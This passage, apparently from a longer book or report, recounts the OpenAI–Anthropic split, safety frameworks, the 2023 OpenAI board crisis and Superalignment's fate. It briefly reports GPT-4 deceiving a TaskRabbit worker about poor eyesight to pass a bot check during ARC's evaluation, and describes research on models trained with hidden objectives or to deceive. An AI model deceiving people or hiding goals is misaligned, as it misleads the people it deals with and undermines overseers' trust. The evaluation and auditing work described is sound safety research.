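Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's work on training models with human feedback, left in January 2021 but did not join them.

### Money, trust and control of research

Dario Amodei's explanations for leaving have become harsher. In OpenAI's announcement, he thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said they shared the goal of safe AI. OpenAI said his project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In June 2026, he told Bloomberg (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) that disagreement about safety was "not sufficient to leave" and that dishonesty had made it hard to stay. Daniela Amodei described the founders to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026)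 as "running towards something versus running away from something".

The two sides had agreed not to disparage each other in public, so their friendly tone in 2020 is poor evidence of what anyone thought then. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people, reported this agreement in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* relays his report at length.

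The accounts conflict most openly over Microsoft's investment. A press report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei called this false in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He also denied leaving because he opposed commercialisation, and pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3. He said the argument had been about how to take investment and commercialise.

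Roose's account partly reconciles the two versions. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safer project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The most likely way to do this was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so Amodei wanted the contract to deny Microsoft any veto over an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either given in to get the deal or never asked, and had then lied about it. Amodei could have believed this and still wanted Microsoft's money. But Roose also reports that Amodei resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI, which is harder to reconcile with his denial.

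His distrust began earlier, in 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI's leaders, looking for money, discussed a plan involving foreign governments. Keach Hagey reported for *The Wall Street Journal*, in an investigation carried by Mint as *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, that Greg Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. Roose's sources described an auction among governments. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) relays a version in which the plan started as a coalition of countries sharing the benefits and risks, and became a contest for early access.

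Whatever the plan was, Amodei objected to it in a December 2017 email to the other executives, warning that it would intensify an arms race and could lead to human rights abuses. He considered resigning. The email is the best evidence that safety was among his real reasons for leaving, since he wrote it three years before he had a company to promote.

Hagey's account also describes a good deal of ordinary office politics. When Musk left in 2018, Dario Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. When Brockman later wanted to work on the language models, Daniela Amodei, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let him join. Dario told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified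 Radford. Dario also felt that he received too little credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* mentions that OpenAI left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

The safety concerns could still be sincere despite these quarrels, because the language project was OpenAI's most promising route to AGI and whoever ran it would have a large say in how carefully the company proceeded. But Amodei's side also used safety to win arguments. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would call a course of action morally right and expect the discussion to end there, which irritated staff who worked on other things. Some OpenAI employees still describe the siblings as power-hungry. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman explains why safety researchers have left OpenAI by saying that "my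 vibes don't really fit" with traditional AI safety.

Distrust also helps to explain why the disagreement lasted, because more discussion will not persuade a manager who thinks his colleagues are misleading him. The managers in Klepper and Thompson's model are honest with each other, but Amodei had stopped believing what Altman told him. During the private test of GPT-3, for example, he asked for the list of approved customers and later claimed to have found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned.

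Amodei's group were both defending an old practice and asking for a new safeguard. OpenAI had already promised in its published charter to help a safer rival, and in 2019 it had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous. In that respect they resemble the laser engineers who left Xerox to continue what it had abandoned. But before they left, they also asked Altman to give the safety team a veto over new products, a safeguard OpenAI had never had.

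### The terms of the "divorce"

Amodei considered moving to DeepMind in 2019, but Kaplan suggested they take the safety-minded staff and found a company instead. In 2020 seven of them planned it in a private Slack channel called BATNA, a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They discussed which researchers to recruit, where to raise money and how many chips they would need.

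Amodei expected Altman to reject the veto but hoped asking for it would win concessions. A veto would have turned his priority into a commitment that outlasted him, if later managers respected it. He had a stronger position than Gebru because the people behind GPT-3 were ready to leave with him, but he still didn't get what he wanted.

The seven then hired lawyers. According to 龙, their agreement with OpenAI gave them several weeks to recruit the staff they wanted, then barred them from recruiting any more for a year. It also let them take some internal research files. OpenAI negotiated over staff and documents, whereas xAI went to court. The seven presumably avoided years of litigation, and OpenAI got a year of protection from recruitment that California law makes hard to obtain in an ordinary employment contract.

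At the end of the December meeting, OpenAI cut off the departing staff's accounts and locked their laptops remotely. A few hours later, the group held its first meeting as a new organisation, which had no chips or data.

### What they carried

Some of their most valuable ideas were already public. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that a model's errors fall in a predictable way as it grows. They measured its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and ample training data, they found roughly that

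L(N) = (C / N)^0.076

where C is a constant. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so the loss falls by 5%. Making it ten times larger cuts the loss by 16%. The gains are small but steady, so a company could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. Amodei had argued for the importance of scale in a 26-page internal essay in 2017, and these measurements supported him.

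"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) had ten authors, five of whom went to Anthropic, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei. But any company could read the paper, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected it, finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported the model's 175 billion parameters, the sources of its training text and its results. At least eight of its 31 authors joined Anthropic. They knew things that readers could learn only in part from the paper, such as how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing. Amodei has said that a lead in training comes from better infrastructure, better data and "trade craft", and rarely from a secret method. He compares the work to aircraft design, where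 knowing how to design the next plane helps more than having a blueprint for one.

Anthropic's early papers suggest that this know-how moved quickly. In December 2021, when the company was less than a year old, Askell, Bai and colleagues published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, with experiments on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Funding was also part of the reason, since Anthropic had raised $124 million by the end of May 2021.

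The same researchers continued OpenAI's work on human feedback. In this method, a person sees two answers from a model and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that score well.

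Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues described how to train models using human comparisons of their behaviour in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano was then at OpenAI and Leike at DeepMind, so both companies had the method before the departures from OpenAI. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published work that used it to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless. They also published their own method, constitutional AI, in which the model itself compares answers using a written list of principles, so developers need fewer human judgements.

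Interpretability depended more on particular people. Few people anywhere worked on it, and most of the effort at OpenAI had relied on Olah. His team there had studied image-recognition networks and found, for instance, parts that detect wheels and windows feeding into a part that detects cars. At Anthropic, he and his colleagues applied the approach to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) examined very small ones, with at most two layers of the type used in GPT-3. It identified a component that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again.

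### Christiano, Barnes and the origin of METR

Christiano founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in 2021. It started with theoretical research, including work on how to make an AI system report what it knows. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, joined him and built a team to test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities.

Before OpenAI and Anthropic released their new models in March 2023, Barnes's team tested whether the models could acquire money, copy themselves to new computers and avoid being shut down. The researchers gave GPT-4 tools and helped it with some steps. In one exercise, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The team concluded that the version it tested could not yet survive and spread by itself. OpenAI changed the model further before releasing it,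 and the team did not test the final version.

The team became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023. As an outside evaluator, it can examine both the parent company and the spinoff, and a developer can't close it down in a reorganisation. But it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and it can't stop a release. It also grew out of a small circle of people with ties to both companies. Christiano was one of the first members of the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board.

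### What OpenAI lost, and for how long

On the day OpenAI announced Amodei's exit, it put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. Altman called safety "a company-wide priority" and a key part of her role. Google and xAI also put safety under an executive with other duties, but at OpenAI the arrangement replaced Amodei, a vice president of research who had tried to get the safety team a veto.

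The company soon hired Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment research. In January 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. People even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

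OpenAI had kept much of the relevant know-how. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe had worked with Christiano and Amodei on a 2020 paper that used human feedback to improve summaries, and all three stayed to work on InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper also lists Askell and Christiano as authors, for work they did before leaving. OpenAI therefore did not have to restart this research, and InstructGPT, its best-known result, came 13 months after the split.

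Interpretability research took longer to recover. OpenAI published little on the inner workings of language models until May 2023, when it used GPT-4 to explain individual parts of GPT-2. That July it founded the Superalignment team under Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI's safety research had recovered within about two and a half years of the departures, judged by new teams and papers.

The departures barely hurt OpenAI's ability to build models. During Amodei's farewell meeting, staff asked in the chat who would now train GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, 20 months later.

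Authority is harder to replace than research output. Clark had been able to block Altman's idea of letting the rapper Kanye West test GPT-3, and Amodei had helped set the direction of all research. Leike led one team, and by 2024 he was losing arguments over computing power. The exits of 2020 left Altman with fewer senior people willing to object, but they don't fully explain why Leike was losing, since Altman had refused the veto while Amodei's group was still there.

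### A chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to demonstrate abilities beyond those other companies had made public. Anthropic thereby gave up the chance to release Claude before ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. OpenAI became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

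Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot before ChatGPT is better evidence than the founders' statements, because the company gave up the chance to be first. But it was a young company with an unpolished product, so it may have given up less than it seems in hindsight. It had also made no promise to wait, and its reason for waiting no longer applied once ChatGPT was out.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its imitators

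In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from a leading developer. The company developed the idea with help from Barnes's team, so both groups that had left OpenAI contributed to it.

The policy borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require stricter precautions for deadlier ones. It assigned AI models to AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic would test its models as they grew and put the required safeguards in place before going further. It promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

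OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies, including xAI and Meta, promised to publish their own frameworks. They also said they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

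Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that when Anthropic publishes a safety policy, people at other companies use it to push for something similar. The order of events and the resemblance between the documents fit that claim. Anthropic gave other companies a model to copy, but much of the pressure to publish came from governments. The British government asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and host governments pressed them again in Seoul.

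The spread of these policies may not contradict the earlier expectation that competitors would be slowest to copy safeguards that delay a release. A promise to pause is such a safeguard, but it delays nothing until a model reaches the danger threshold, and the company making the promise decides when that has happened. In 2023 the thresholds looked distant. The policies would be tested when a company had to choose between following its policy and releasing its next model.

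### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

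Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had turned out to be less conclusive than it had hoped, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model against theft by a powerful state, were too much for one company to manage alone. Governments had shown less interest in regulation than it had expected in 2023. Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its competitors raced ahead.

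This last argument is serious. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, less careful developers will build the most capable models, and the careful company will lose the revenue that pays for its safety research. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a safety commitment that applies only when competitors match it offers little protection in a race. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft, welcomed the plans for greater openness but worried that without a clear line, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

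OpenAI had moved in this direction first, revising its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had copied Anthropic's policy in 2023, and by 2026 both companies had made their promises depend on what their competitors did. They seem to have converged on a lower standard, at least in what they commit to do.

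Anthropic's behaviour has been better than that comparison suggests. Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws, including 271 in Firefox, and that this had hurt the company commercially. Cutting off access from China had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, then a large share of its revenue. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration barred the company from Pentagon business, Anthropic sued, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead.

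Amodei says he also chose a business that would create fewer such conflicts. Anthropic sells mainly to companies, which he thinks reward trust, while consumer apps funded by advertising have to maximise the time people spend on them. Acton had also wanted WhatsApp to charge its users instead of carrying advertising. But selling to companies does not reduce the pressure to have the best model. A week before Anthropic dropped its pledge, Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amodei had admitted commercial pressure made safety hard to maintain.

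The founders' priority has lasted for more than five years, through decisions that cost the company money, but less of it is now a commitment. If Amodei left or changed his mind, version 3.0 of the policy would restrain his successor less than the original would have. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses some of the company's directors, but Amodei describes the trust as another group of imperfect people.

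### Did the split speed up the race?

Some critics think the founders of Anthropic made AI more dangerous by giving OpenAI a competitor. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, starts its case against them before the split, with their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. It may be fair to criticize them for that work, but the split can't have caused it. To blame the split, critics have to show that someone developed AI faster because Anthropic existed.

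Hao and Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. They decided to release their own, ChatGPT, within weeks instead of waiting for GPT-4. If this is right, Anthropic helped to set off the race by building Claude, even though it was holding the model back to avoid one. Rivals can hear about an unreleased model when their staff have friends at the company that built it.

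Anthropic was soon competing openly, telling investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch. Amodei had originally planned a laboratory of about 50 people, but Anthropic now employs thousands. His sister told Roose that the founders ask themselves whether they might accidentally make things worse. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says that without the rivalry, the AI boom "might not have arrived so quickly".

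That cautious claim is probably as much as the evidence supports. OpenAI had Microsoft's money before the split, and every rich company could learn from OpenAI's published papers that larger models would work better. GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have launched a chatbot some months later, and Google would have had to respond to that one. If Amodei's group had stayed, they might also have helped OpenAI go faster, since they had built its best model. Their departure split a strong team, and both halves had to hire replacements.

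Amodei replies that a careful competitor can start a "race to the top". He argues that a company can do more to change its rivals' behaviour by showing that safe practices can succeed than an employee can by arguing with the boss. In his account, customers and job applicants favour the better company, the others copy it, and it doesn't matter who wins. In 2026 he added that the trustworthy companies should act together, so that the rest look bad if they refuse to follow.

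The spread of safety frameworks is the strongest support for this theory, and SB 53 made some of what had been voluntary legally required. Amodei's other example is weaker. He told Bloomberg that Google began interpretability research after Anthropic did, but Olah had done such work at Google before he joined OpenAI. Google DeepMind did expand it later, with a team led by Neel Nanda. Nanda had worked under Olah at Anthropic, so at least part of the credit belongs to a researcher who changed jobs. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If good practice won customers and staff reliably enough, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear that a pause would leave it behind.

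In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for help from outside the market: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an agreement among developers on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. The episode supports Amodei's theory to the extent that one rival copied another within days. But Amodei also wanted an agreement because neither company was willing to slow down by itself, and neither had made a commitment to slow down that the other could copy.

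## OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023

Amodei's group left OpenAI without winning the safety veto they had asked for. OpenAI's non-profit board still controlled the for-profit company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023. Within days almost all the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. Over the next year OpenAI closed two teams that worked on long-term safety, and several of their researchers went to Anthropic.

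Much of the evidence about those days comes from testimony in Musk's 2026 lawsuit. The witnesses spoke under oath, but they had interests of their own. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares when he testified, and both he and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had founded AI companies.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

All four directors who voted chose to remove Altman. They were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

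Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the other directors' request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Murati supplied much of the material, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). Toner testified that their complaints had strengthened the board's existing concerns.

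Some of the complaints were about safety. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's internal safety board evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court that the model was not very dangerous but that the company needed to get used to following its own rules, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. Altman had also launched ChatGPT without telling the board.

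Other complaints seem to have been about ordinary management problems. In 2022 Murati wrote Altman a list of criticisms, one of which was that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and he had not tried to deceive the directors.

The crisis was still a governance dispute, because the directors depended on Altman for information about the company they were supposed to oversee. McCauley said they no longer trusted what he told them enough to base decisions on it. If she was right, the board had legal authority over the release of dangerous technology but might not hear about a release in time to stop it.

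### How the staff reversed the decision

The board made Murati interim chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification of Altman's dismissal, and Toner testified that Murati did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" it. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati could have legitimized the dismissal herself by telling her team that her complaints had contributed to it.

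On the night of Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The next day more than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in protest. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply" regretted his role. Altman returned late on Tuesday.

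The board could choose who ran OpenAI, but employees were free to leave. If almost all of them had left at once, the directors would have kept the contracts, the name and the trained models, with few people left who could improve the models. Microsoft would have gained the people who understood technology it already had a licence to use.

Gebru's offer to leave gave her no leverage over Google because Google could do without her. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had argued that even OpenAI's founders would be dispensable once the company was close to AGI. But in November 2023 OpenAI clearly could not do without its staff as a group, and Microsoft's offer to hire them removed the usual obstacle to leaving together, which is finding jobs for everyone.

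Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said he had wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned, and vetoed at least two. Nadella called their views suggestions. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had just offered jobs to its entire staff, so it could influence the outcome without making demands.

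### The share sale

The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares, mostly from staff, at a valuation of $86 billion. That weekend, The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. The Information also reported that the sale resumed when Altman came back.

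If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion in shares, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, because former staff and other investors could also sell. For many people, the sale would have been the first chance to turn shares from several years into cash.

The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back but a much weaker reason to go to Microsoft, since a mass departure would have destroyed most of the value of their OpenAI shares. Microsoft promised to match their pay, though its assurance that there were jobs for everyone was apparently only verbal. The signatories would therefore do best if they never had to carry out their threat. The directors might have guessed this and refused to give way, but they would have risked the company if they were wrong. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not "care if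 everyone quits", so some of them may have considered refusing.

Some of the 750 signatories had motives other than greed or trust in Altman. Campbell signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay, even though he had been deceptive at times, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Sutskever gave much the same reason for changing sides and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported.

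Once a few hundred people had signed the letter, even employees who agreed with the board had good reason to sign, because a holdout would have been left with shares in an empty company. The letter shows how much the staff feared OpenAI's collapse, but it is weak evidence of how many thought the directors were wrong about Altman.

During the crisis, the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea. The merger would have brought Amodei back to run the company he had left, but it would not have stopped the staff from going to Microsoft.

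The directors made the threat more effective by explaining so little. Employees knew the chief executive, but the board gave them only a vague sentence about his candour, and the 52 pages of evidence stayed private. Sutskever later criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff on its side, although it would still have had to persuade them to risk the share sale.

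Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. Campbell testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. An outside investigation into the accusations against Altman produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. The board could still dismiss the chief executive, but everyone now knew what would probably happen if it tried. McCauley concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly, because a company's own directors might not be able to restrain it.

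### What OpenAI promised the Superalignment team

Sutskever led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, so the crisis also deprived the team of its most powerful supporter. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 and given it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains why the company thought it needed new methods. Developers trained models using people's judgements of the answers, but people would be unable to judge the work of a system far more capable than they were. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run many copies of it. To do this, the team had to find a way to train the system with AI help on tasks too hard for people to check, search its behaviour and inner workings for problems, and test the whole process on models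 that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. If the tests missed these models, researchers could not rely on the same tests for a model they were unsure about.

Leike said most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined the new one, as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. This gave alignment work a larger team and a co-founder to argue for it. It also put most of OpenAI's alignment researchers in one group that depended on two people.

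OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that nobody ever told the team whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until a large amount in the fourth year.

The difference matters for judging whether OpenAI kept its promise. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, in an article that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Their figure is a share of the total at the time, while the promise was a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and 200 a year later. The generous reading would give the team 20 units a year, or 10% of the new total, and the less generous one 5 units,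 or 2.5%. Receiving 1% to 2% of the new total would mean 2 to 4 units, which is less than under either reading.

OpenAI could have kept the promise only under the third reading, which let it deliver nearly everything in the last year. The company closed the team after ten months. The promise was vague enough that nobody could prove OpenAI had broken it while the team existed.

A researcher told *The New Yorker* that most of the team's computing power came from the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better machines for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Leike said of the team, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." If he was right, the announcement helped OpenAI keep safety researchers, whether or not the computing power arrived.

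Kahn's sources disagreed about how much the board crisis contributed to the team's shortage of computing power. Five said the shortage became worse after November 2023. Sutskever had no role in the team from then on, and nobody else had enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true. If the shortage did exist from the start, the team lacked computing power even when Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, was in charge.

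Sutskever announced his exit in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Sutskever's departure was less clearly a protest than Leike's. Sutskever, who then founded Safe Superintelligence, later testified that he had left because he "had a big new vision", as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports. OpenAI told the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs.

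### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is a loss of about 47% in a few months, compared with the 12% of ordinary hires who left within a year in Kim's study of technology firms.

Kokotajlo published no list and did not explain whom he had counted. He had resigned in April, so he presumably relied on memory for the first figure and on friends at OpenAI for the second. Goldman names ten people who had left, and Kokotajlo is the eleventh. If they all belonged to his original 30, they account for most of the 14 departures.

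The starting figure is more doubtful. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members after its leaders resigned, and other people at OpenAI also worked on preparing for AGI. He must have either defined the group narrowly or left someone out. If the real group had 45 members and 14 left, the loss would be 31%, which is still high but well below half. His figures also don't show whether OpenAI hired replacements.

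He had criticized the company and called the race to AGI "reckless", so he had a reason to choose a narrow definition. But OpenAI, which had the staff lists, gave no other number, and its spokesperson answered him only with a general statement about its safety record. The count is good enough to show that many of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers left in 2024, but too imprecise to compare with other companies' losses.

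Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than walking out together. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. He also acknowledged that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could continue similar work, moves that a headcount does not show.

### Shares in exchange for silence

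Kokotajlo could speak because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that this restriction existed. Employees who refused to sign would lose their vested shares, and OpenAI could take back the shares of those who signed and later broke the agreement. Kokotajlo said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

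These terms gave OpenAI continued power over people who had already left. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former staff also depended on the company to organise sales and could fear being excluded from them. The secrecy clause kept outsiders from learning that former staff had a financial reason to stay silent.

Vox published the terms in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. His signature makes it harder to accept that he did not know, though it does not prove that he lied, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause.

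The company had never used the clause, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. Some of the anonymous sources who told Kahn about broken computing promises said they feared losing their shares, and outsiders had good reason to want to know about those promises.

Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual, but their confidentiality duties remained. The exception for mutual promises presumably left agreements like the one with Anthropic's founders in place.

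In June 2024, thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed under his own name, and six others signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

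OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms, and California's SB 53 later met part of the second request. The last request was still unmet in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information outside the company.

### What went to Anthropic

Leike continued to work at Anthropic on how to train models more capable than their supervisors. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a paper from his OpenAI team, had shown that a strong model could learn from a weaker one and still outperform it. At least five of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by August 2024, including Leike and the first author, Collin Burns.

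In 2025 both men co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with Wen, Ankner and colleagues, which went further by removing the supervisor. The researchers had a model label a set of examples, such as whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and searched for the labels that fitted together best. They then trained the model on its own labels. On several standard tests this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. It worked only when the model already understood the idea in question, so the method could not teach it new ones.

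Another part of the old plan, testing safety methods on deliberately misaligned models, appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another former member of Superalignment, co-wrote the paper. But Anthropic had published experiments on deliberately deceptive models in January 2024, before either of them arrived, so it did not need them to bring the idea.

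The work on unsupervised elicitation is better evidence that the split moved a research programme, because two of its leading researchers moved to Anthropic and the research continued there. However, Anthropic could also have built on the published paper without them.

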